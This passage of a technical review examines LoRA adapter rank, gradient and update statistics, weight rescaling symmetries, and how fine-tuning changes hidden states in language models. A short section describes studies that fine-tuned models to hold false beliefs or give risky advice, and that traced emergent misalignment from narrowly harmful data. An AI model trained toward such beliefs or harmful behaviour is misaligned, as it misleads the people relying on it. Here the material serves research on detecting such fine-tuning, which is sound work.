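Sawant rejects a related explanation, that larger layers have more parameters, because the effect persists among the query adapters, whose underlying matrices are all the same size. But an adapter of rank 48 has three times as many weights as one of rank 16 on the same matrix. Dividing each layer's gradient size by $\sqrt r$ would show how much feedback remains.

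Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Intrinsic Dimensionality Alignment*, use a measure of gradient concentration instead of size. They compute an entropy-based effective rank for the gradients of full fine-tuning and find that it can be more than 100 times the usual LoRA rank. Their method, RaLoRA, brings the two ranks closer without adding parameters.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes splitting an adapter into blocks along the diagonal, which can raise the rank of its update without adding parameters. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an ordinary adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 parameters. Sixteen adapters of rank 8, each linking 256 inputs to 256 outputs, have the same number of parameters, but their combined update can have a rank of 128. However, fifteen sixteenths of the update's entries must be zero.

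RaLoRA gained 4.47 points over standard LoRA on GSM8K and 5.69 on HumanEval, according to *Gradient Intrinsic Dimensionality Alignment*, Paper Notes' summary of the paper. Ye and colleagues thus reach the opposite conclusion from Sawant about gradient-guided ranks, but the two studies tested quite different things.

| | Sawant | Ye and colleagues (RaLoRA) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | GRPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
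| Statistic | Size of the adapter's gradient | Effective rank of the full gradient |
| Use of the statistic | Moves parameters between layers | Sets the number of blocks within a layer |
| Compared with | Same rank in every layer | Standard LoRA |
| Change on GSM8K | −4.5 points | +4.47 points |

An extended version, RaLoRA-Pro, gained 5.23 points on GSM8K. It also moves parameters between layers, based on how sensitive the loss is to each one. This makes it closer to Sawant's design, but the training objective and block structure still differ.

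A gain over standard LoRA could come from the blocks alone, rather than from using the gradient's effective rank to choose how many each layer gets. Testing this would require comparing RaLoRA with a version that gives every layer the same number of blocks and one that shuffles the numbers between layers. Effective rank may be a poor guide because noise also raises it, so a layer with noisy gradients would get more blocks whether or not it had more to learn. Measurements can also vary widely: for gradients of the same Qwen models, Li and colleagues found effective ranks in the hundreds, while Lan and colleagues found ranks around ten. A rank-8 adapter would need dozens of blocks to match a rank in the hundreds, but only one or two to match a rank around ten.

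### The rank an update has and the rank a task needs

*LAARA* (2026), another allocation method, makes the assumption behind such designs explicit. It computes the effective rank of each layer's Fisher information and assumes that a compact update is enough for a layer with a low value, while a layer with a high value needs a larger adapter. But a measured rank describes one run's gradients or update, while the rank a task needs is the lowest among all the updates that would work.

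*Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (2026), which deals with models that control robots, gives a definition of the required rank. For a target loss $L_\star$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, it is the smallest $r$ for which some update of rank $r$ or less brings the loss to within $\varepsilon$ of the target:

$$r_{\text{required}}=\min\{\,r:\ L(W_0+BA)\le L_\star+\varepsilon\ \text{ for some } B, A \text{ of rank } r\,\}.$$

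If full fine-tuning reaches the target, the required rank can't be higher than the rank of its update, but it can be far lower. Suppose a task only requires a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs to add $u$ to its output when the input is $v$. If $v$ has length 1, the rank-one update $uv^\top$ does this. So does $uv^\top+N$ for any matrix $N$ with $Nv=0$, and most such updates have rank 1,000. If $v$ is the only input pattern in the training data, all these updates give the same loss, so lowering the loss doesn't require removing $N$.

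Stable rank isn't even an upper limit on the rank a task requires. The matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1 has a stable rank of 2.0, but reproducing it exactly on inputs spread evenly over all directions requires rank 100. If the tolerance is half the initial squared error, rank 1 is enough, because the strongest direction alone removes slightly more than half of that error. The required rank therefore depends on how close to the target one wants to get, which no statistic of the update measures.

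Schulman trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning on GSM8K and MATH, trying a range of learning rates for each LoRA rank and for full fine-tuning. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. On a larger set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B-Base learned almost identically at every rank tested when each used its best learning rate. Mukherjee and colleagues found, however, that full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning produces updates of nearly full rank.

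Schulman had expected low ranks to be enough because a right-or-wrong reward provides at most about one bit of information per answer. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so its rewards provided at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters.

The same argument helps explain why the full update has a high rank. In the kind of reinforcement learning that Schulman used, all information about the reward reaches the model through each answer's advantage, which is a single number. This number multiplies a gradient matrix that has a contribution from every token in the answer. The sum of hundreds of thousands of these matrices can have components in every direction, even if the rewards conveyed little information. The update's rank then reflects the variety of the sampled text, along with the optimiser and rounding.

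Experimental results are mixed on whether rank 1 is sufficient. Counting bits doesn't prove that it is, since an adapter might have room for the information and still be unable to express the right change. *Tina* partly supports Schulman's result. Its LoRA-trained 1.5-billion-parameter models match or beat other reinforcement-learning models built on the same base. But *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025), which compared more than 12 adapter methods, found that rank-1 adapters and other very small ones severely limited what the model learned in reasoning tasks.

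One successful rank-1 run proves that the required rank is at most 1 for that model, task and target, but a failed run may only mean that training did not find a good rank-1 update, perhaps because of its learning rate. Schulman found that LoRA works best with a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so reusing the full fine-tuning rate can easily make LoRA look too weak.

Poor results at high rank make the influence of training especially clear. Any update available at rank 8 is also available at rank 64, so a higher rank can't make the best possible update worse. Yet *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that under GRPO, raising the LoRA rank beyond a threshold made training collapse. With DoRA, a variant of LoRA that handles the magnitude and direction of the weights separately, Qwen3-8B scored 84.0% on hard mathematics problems at rank 16 and 75.0% at rank 64, in one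 run each. *Structure Over Scale* also reports that full fine-tuning, which doesn't limit rank, produced updates of lower effective rank than adapters with less than 0.6% as many parameters.

In supervised fine-tuning, low-rank adapters do run out of capacity. When Schulman trained on two large datasets of instructions and reasoning examples, the low-rank adapters at first kept up with full fine-tuning but then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. This fits a rough calculation based on earlier work Schulman cites, which found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters can store about 6 million bits. Language-model losses are around 1 bit per token, so memorising much more than 6 million tokens would exceed that capacity. Schulman notes that learning what generalises should take less capacity than memorising everything.

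Rank is also an incomplete measure of capacity. In one of Schulman's comparisons, rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices did worse than rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward matrices, although both had about 250 million parameters. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) therefore varies both the rank and the choice of matrices when measuring how much capacity a task needs.

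Sweeps of this kind could also show whether any statistic of an update predicts the adapter rank a task requires. One would fully fine-tune a model on a range of tasks, record the stable rank and effective rank of each update, and then find the smallest adapter that matches each result, tuning the learning rate at every size. A strong correlation between a statistic and the required rank across tasks would justify using that statistic to choose adapter ranks, even though the two are different quantities.

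## From weight statistics to learned representations

The effect of an update depends on the hidden states it acts on, but measures of rank and sparsity don't include those states. Very different sets of weights can also compute the same function, and these statistics can differ greatly between them.

### Weighting an update by its inputs

When a layer receives a hidden state $x$, the update changes its output by

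$$\Delta W x=\sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot x)\,u_i .$$

The output patterns $u_i$ are at right angles to one another, so the average energy of this change is

$$\sum_i\sigma_i^2\;\mathbb E\bigl[(v_i\cdot x)^2\bigr].$$

The rank measures use only the singular values $\sigma_i$. A direction's effect on the output also depends on how much of its input pattern the hidden states contain, and this can reverse the order of the directions. Suppose an update has singular values of 10 and 1, and the inputs typically have a size of 0.01 along the first input pattern and 1 along the second. The first direction then typically changes the output by 0.1 and the second by 1.

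| Direction | Singular value | Typical input | Typical change in output | Share of update's energy | Share of output change's energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 99% | 1% |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 99% |

The dominant direction of the weight update supplies about 1% of the change in output, so keeping only that direction would discard nearly all of the update's effect. If the inputs along the two patterns are uncorrelated, the changes in output have a stable rank of 1.01, the same as the update's, but a different direction dominates them.

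An evenly spread update can also have a concentrated effect. If $\Delta W$ is the $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$ identity matrix, its stable rank is 1,000, and the change it makes to each output equals the hidden state. If half of each hidden state's energy lies along one shared direction, then half of the output changes' energy does too, and their stable rank is about 2.

One can correct for the inputs by computing the rank measures on $\Delta W C^{1/2}$, where $C$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over some text. The energy of this matrix equals the average energy of the change in output. The result should depend on the text, because an update may change outputs a lot on mathematics problems and very little on small talk. The correction could matter in practice, because in the six released models that Ruscio and Thompson examined, the leading activation directions held a far smaller share of the update's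 energy than of the activation variance.

This covers only one layer with fixed inputs. In a fine-tuned network the earlier layers have usually changed too, so the layer receives $x+\Delta x$ and its output changes by

$$\Delta W x+W\Delta x+\Delta W\Delta x .$$

The middle term passes on changes from earlier layers, so a late layer can produce very different hidden states even if its own weights have not changed.

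### Different weights for the same function

A rotation can even out a matrix's entries without changing its singular values, as in the Hadamard example. If a layer's gradient is the 2 by 2 identity matrix, rotating the layer's input coordinates by 45 degrees raises the normalised ℓ1/ℓ2 ratio from 0.71 to 1.00 and leaves the stable rank at 2.

One can rotate a real language model in this way without changing the function it computes. *ARO* (2026) explains that this holds exactly for a transformer with RMSNorm, which divides each hidden state by its root mean square, if one rotation is applied consistently to every matrix that reads from or writes to the hidden state. If RMSNorm has a separate scale for each coordinate, one must first merge those scales into the neighbouring matrices. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries, which most rotations change, so *Toward Manifest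 Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) treats LayerNorm as a restriction on the exact symmetries.

Stable rank survives rotations but not unequal rescaling. In plain attention, the score for a pair of tokens is the dot product of a query, $W_Qx$, and a key, $W_Kx'$. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) gives the general rule: multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix $A$ and the keys by $A^{-\top}$ leaves every score unchanged. With two coordinates, the score is $q_1k_1+q_2k_2$, so we can divide $q_1$ by 10 and multiply $k_1$ by 10. A given change to $q_1$ now has ten times the effect on the score, which makes the gradient for its weights ten times as large. If the query gradient was the identity, it becomes

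$$\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and its stable rank falls from 2 to 101/100, or 1.01.

If we rewrite both the base model and the fine-tuned model like this, the update changes in the opposite way to the gradient, and the first row of the query update becomes ten times smaller. An update that was the identity then has singular values of 0.1 and 1. Its stable rank is also 1.01, but the second coordinate dominates the update while the first dominates the gradient. Before the rewrite, the two coordinates had equal weight in both the update and the gradient. The rewrite does not change either model's answers.

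Rewriting the weights of only one of the two models can produce a large "update" without changing the model's behavior. If someone copies a model, doubles its query weights and halves its key weights, the copy behaves exactly like the original, but the update to the query matrix is as large as the original matrix.

Most current language models allow fewer of these changes to queries and keys because they use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) points out that the general rule then fails, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that the only rotations still allowed are separate ones within each pair. The example above is no longer exact if its two coordinates form a pair. But multiplying both coordinates of a pair by the same number still commutes with the rotation, so we can rescale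 one pair relative to another. With two pairs, this rescaling could give a 4 by 4 identity gradient singular values of 10, 10, 1 and 1, reducing its stable rank from 4 to 2.02. Some models also normalise each query and key before comparing them, which rules out unequal rescaling within a head.

Rotary embeddings do not restrict the value and output matrices in this way. According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), any invertible transformation of a head's values leaves the head's output unchanged if the output matrix undoes it. The full fall in stable rank from 2 to 1.01 is therefore possible for these matrices.

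### Does the choice of weights matter in practice?

In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) tested whether rescaling a model without changing its predictions can change decisions based on gradients. Kim gave each attention head a single scaling factor, which changes the size of the head's gradient relative to other heads but not its stable rank. In 66 tests on the layers of text classifiers, the predictions stayed the same, but in the median test only one of the three heads with the largest gradients was still in the top three after rescaling. For one classifier, Kim removed the 22 heads with the smallest gradients from each of two equivalent versions. The two sets of removed heads differed in four heads, and accuracy after removal was 50.9% for one version and 94.8% for the other.

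Kim chose these scaling factors deliberately. In eight public models, factors between 0.84 and 1.08 were enough to balance the paired matrices, so natural imbalances seem much milder. However, some compression tools routinely rescale paired matrices, and a gradient measured afterward depends on the scaling the tool applied.

Quantities that don't change under rescaling are safer. Kim found that multiplying the norm of each block of weights by the norm of its gradient gave the same top three heads in every test. For updates in plain attention, one could measure the change in the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, which is the same under any of the rewrites. But a stable score may still be a poor one, since removing the heads selected using balanced gradients could also harm accuracy.

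The choice of weights does affect later training. Suppose a model's output is the product $ab$ of two weights, and Adam lowers each weight by 0.01. The product falls from 1 to 0.98 if the weights start at (1, 1), but to 0.90 if they start at (10, 0.1). Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, rescaled the paired matrices of a language model with 124 million parameters partway through training. This barely changed the validation loss at that point, but the final perplexity was 3.8 higher than without rescaling. Balancing the matrices again during training removed almost all of the difference. The concentration of a gradient may therefore help predict what the optimiser will do next, even though it isn't a property of the function the model has learned.

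### Sparse hidden states on difficult questions

Measures of concentration in hidden states are easy to confuse with those for gradients. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured the share of energy in the largest 5% or 10% of entries of the final hidden state at the end of each prompt. This share was higher for harder questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, three sparsity measures each had a correlation above 0.89 in absolute value with the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The effect is noisy for single questions and appears mainly in the last layers.

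The share also rose when they added wrong options to multiple-choice questions, wrote prompts that contradicted the model's knowledge, or lengthened the context from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Extra options make a prompt longer as well as harder, so length may explain part of their effect.

Jin and colleagues held the weights fixed and varied the input, and a hidden state involves no loss, so none of this is evidence about gradients. Hidden states and gradients are linked algebraically, because the gradient from one token is $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ is the error and $x$ is the activation, and its ℓ1/ℓ2 ratio is $\rho(\delta)\,\rho(x)$. But this ratio depends on $\delta$ as much as on $x$. If a harder question lowers $\rho(x)$ from 0.70 to 0.65 and raises $\rho(\delta)$ from 0.10 to 0.20, the hidden state becomes sparser while the gradient's ratio rises from 0.07 to 0.13 and its rank stays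 at 1.

Jin and colleagues also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch on an artificial set of facts and rules. The share of energy in the top 5% of entries rose from about 0.275 to 0.315 early in training, then fell to 0.278 by step 5,000, while accuracy stayed around 75%. They interpret the rise as the selection of useful features and the fall as their consolidation into a richer representation.

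Independent Gaussian entries would give a share of 0.279. By this measure, the hidden states were about as even as Gaussian noise both before training and at the end, when the model had learned most of the material. At step 2,500, the share differed little between memorised facts (0.296) and the hardest questions (0.301), although accuracy was 81% on the facts and 38% on the questions.

### The rank of representations during post-training

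Effective rank can also be measured on a matrix of hidden states from many texts. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) took the final hidden state for each of 15,000 passages of web text and computed the order-1 member of the Rényi family from the variances along the matrix's principal components. In Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, this effective rank rose during SFT and DPO and fell during reinforcement learning.

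Reinforcement-learning updates also tend to have a lower stable rank than SFT updates, but this is a separate finding, because a concentrated update can raise or lower the rank of the representations. Suppose the hidden states vary along two directions, with variances of 1 and 0.01, which gives an effective rank of 1.06. A rank-one update that scales the weak direction by ten raises the effective rank to 2, while a rank-one update that deletes that direction lowers it to 1.

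The three stages also used different data and followed one another, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more mathematics contest problems than before with 16 attempts at each, but fewer with 256. A lower representation rank would fit this loss of variety in its attempts, though Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

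They also removed directions from the hidden states of pretrained models. When they kept only the ten directions in which hidden states vary most, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 97.0% to 15.5% in OLMo 2 7B and from 83.8% to 22.5% in Pythia-1B. Removing the strongest directions reduced accuracy only slightly. These directions were therefore neither sufficient nor especially important for this task, much like the dominant gradient directions in small classifiers.

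Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, made a better-controlled comparison by training the same base models with SFT and with reinforcement learning on the same data set. They used a sparse crosscoder, a network that describes the hidden states of several models using one shared set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The base and tuned models shared most features. SFT quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training.

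The models also behaved differently outside mathematics. Accuracy on SciQ science questions was 78.5% for the base Qwen3-4B, 51.8% after SFT and 89.5% after reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues then looked for features that were more active in the reinforcement-learning model on questions that only it had answered correctly. Switching these features off made the reinforcement-learning model worse, and amplifying them made the base model better. This links particular features to behaviour, which cannot be done by measuring the rank of the hidden states.

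### Shifts left by narrow fine-tuning

Averaging the change in hidden states can reveal what a model was trained on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models trained for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their hidden states at each of the first five tokens.

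Adding this average difference to the fine-tuned model's hidden states made it write text resembling its training data. Another language model, given these results, identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models after five test prompts. Without the differences, it identified the purpose for only 39% after 50 prompts.

To test what the shift does, they replaced the part of each hidden state along the average difference with the original model's value. All three models tested then predicted the fine-tuning data worse, and two of them predicted ordinary text better, which suggests the shift is a form of overfitting. Replacing other directions that the model uses had almost no effect in most cases, so the result was not simply due to disturbing the hidden states. The third model, Gemma 3 1B, was more sensitive to any replacement.

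The shift depends on the training data having a common theme. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training texts weakened it considerably, and broad chat training left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues did not measure the rank of the weight updates, so their results don't show whether a readable shift goes with a concentrated update.

A shift shared by all hidden states can also make separate measurements agree. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on narrowly harmful data and found that the hidden states for training prompts and for unrelated test prompts moved in similar directions. In one measure, they reconstructed each test prompt's shift from the average training shift and the main directions of variation around it. If fine-tuning added the same vector to every hidden state, the average alone would reconstruct the test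 shifts perfectly. Subtracting the average from both the training and test shifts first would show whether they have anything more specific in common.

### Where representations change

Researchers have long observed that fine-tuning changes the later layers' representations most. This could simply reflect larger weight changes near the output. Billa (2026) tested this explanation with 240 runs in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*. Billa compared the hidden states for 290 texts at seven depths before and after training, using a distance that ignores rotations. In 189 of 190 ordinary runs, this distance increased towards the output.

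For the control, Billa rescaled each layer's weight change after every training step to 0.1% of the norm of that layer's weights. This equalises the size of the weight changes, but not of the gradients, and preserves the direction of each weight change. The table gives the slope of representational change with depth for models trained to predict the next token. In sequential blocks, the feed-forward part receives the attention part's output, while in parallel blocks both parts receive the same hidden state.

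| Model | Blocks | Ordinary training | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Differences in the size of the weight changes could explain the whole slope in Pythia-160M but none of it in OPT-125M or GPT-2. The pattern did not hold in the larger models, where the slope with equal steps was 0.27 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.10 in OPT-1.3B. Most of these conditions had only one run.

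Equal weight changes therefore produce very different profiles of representational change, depending on architecture and scale. A slope that remains under the control does not show that the later layers are the ones that learn the task, because each layer also passes on changes from the layers before it. Some training objectives gave the early layers almost no gradient, so when the control enlarged those layers' steps to the standard size, it mostly amplified noise.

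### A concentrated gradient that led to a mechanism

In at least one case, a concentrated gradient has helped explain what an edit does. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that rarely stops reasoning once it starts. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it finished at most two of 500 mathematics answers and scored 15.4%. Syed collected correct answers that the model had written with its reasoning mode off and rewrote them as reasoning that ends. Syed then summed each weight's absolute gradient over this data and trained only the weights with the largest totals.

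Training 1,398 of the model's 873 million weights raised the score to 42.9%, and training only 140 gave 39.0%. Of the 1,398 weights, 888 were in four columns of matrices in the first three layers. Each column multiplies one entry of the layer's input, and these four entries were almost constant. Their averages were between 5 and 40 times their standard deviations, compared with 0.24 times or less for a typical entry in the same layers.

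The gradient formula shows why constant inputs produce large gradients. The gradient for column $c$ is $\sum_t\delta_t x_{t,c}$. If the input entry $x_{t,c}$ always has about the same value $\mu_c$, this is roughly $\mu_c\sum_t\delta_t$, so any component the errors share adds up. If the input keeps changing sign, that component tends to cancel. Syed suggests that the training data push the model toward the same change everywhere, which is to finish sooner.

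Changing a column by $\Delta_c$ adds $x_{t,c}\Delta_c$ to the layer's output. Because the input $x_{t,c}$ is almost constant, this addition is close to the fixed vector $\mu_c\Delta_c$ at every token. Calculated from Syed's averages and standard deviations, the constant part makes up between 96% and 99.9% of the energy that each edited column adds. For a typical input entry, it would be about 5% or less. Many networks can add a constant vector through bias terms, but this model's linear layers have none, so using an almost constant input is the easiest alternative.

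A recognisable pattern in the weights may be irrelevant to behaviour. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes five edited models that contained a recognisable unit but whose accuracy came from other changes. Syed therefore needed further tests, starting with different choices of weights. The scores are averages of two samples.

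| Weights changed | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.4% |
| Largest gradients | 1,398 | 42.9% |
| Random positions | 1,398 | 16.3% |
| Only the edit's part in the four columns | 888 | 24.9% |
| Only the rest of the edit | 510 | 32.7% |
| The four columns, trained on their own | 4,096 | 44.9% |
| Four random columns of the same matrices | 4,096 | 20.5% |

The random controls show that the choice of weights matters at this size, but not for larger edits, since 139,750 random weights gave 43.4%. Training the four columns alone produced the improvement, but in the original edit the other 510 weights contributed at least as much to it.

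In the decisive test, Syed calculated the constant vectors that the separately trained four-column edit should add, one for each of the three layers, and added them to the hidden states of the unedited model. On 96 problems, the model with the added vectors scored 45.8%, compared with 42.7% for the edited model and 11.5% for the original. It finished 57 answers, while the edited model finished 69 and the original finished 1. The vectors therefore reproduced the gain in accuracy but not quite all of the effect on stopping. Accuracy was only about 21% when all three vectors were written into one column of the first layer, so it matters where in the network they enter.

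This supports a claim about the four-column edit, not about every weight with a large gradient, because Syed did not test whether the other 510 weights also act as constant vectors. It is also unclear how the vectors stop the loops. They do not simply make the end-of-reasoning marker more likely everywhere. The original model would usually have stopped at the points where the edited model did, so the edit seems to help the model reach such points. The edit added little mathematical ability, since the original model scored 41.0% with its reasoning mode off.

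The rank of an edit reveals little about how it works, as a second edit of the same model shows. GPT-6 Astra, a much larger model from OpenAI, had rewritten 131,072 weights in two later layers without using gradients. Syed found that its change to each matrix has rank one. The four-column edit has a similar rank, one or two in each matrix, but works differently. The amount that Astra's edit adds depends heavily on the input, and only 37–46% of its energy is constant. With 32,768 tokens available, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and the 1,398-weight edit 45.7%, but with 4,096 tokens the scores were 6.7% and 39.5%. Combining Astra's edit with a larger gradient-based edit at half strength raised the score at 32,768 tokens to 62.2%, though Syed chose that strength from three tested on the same problems.
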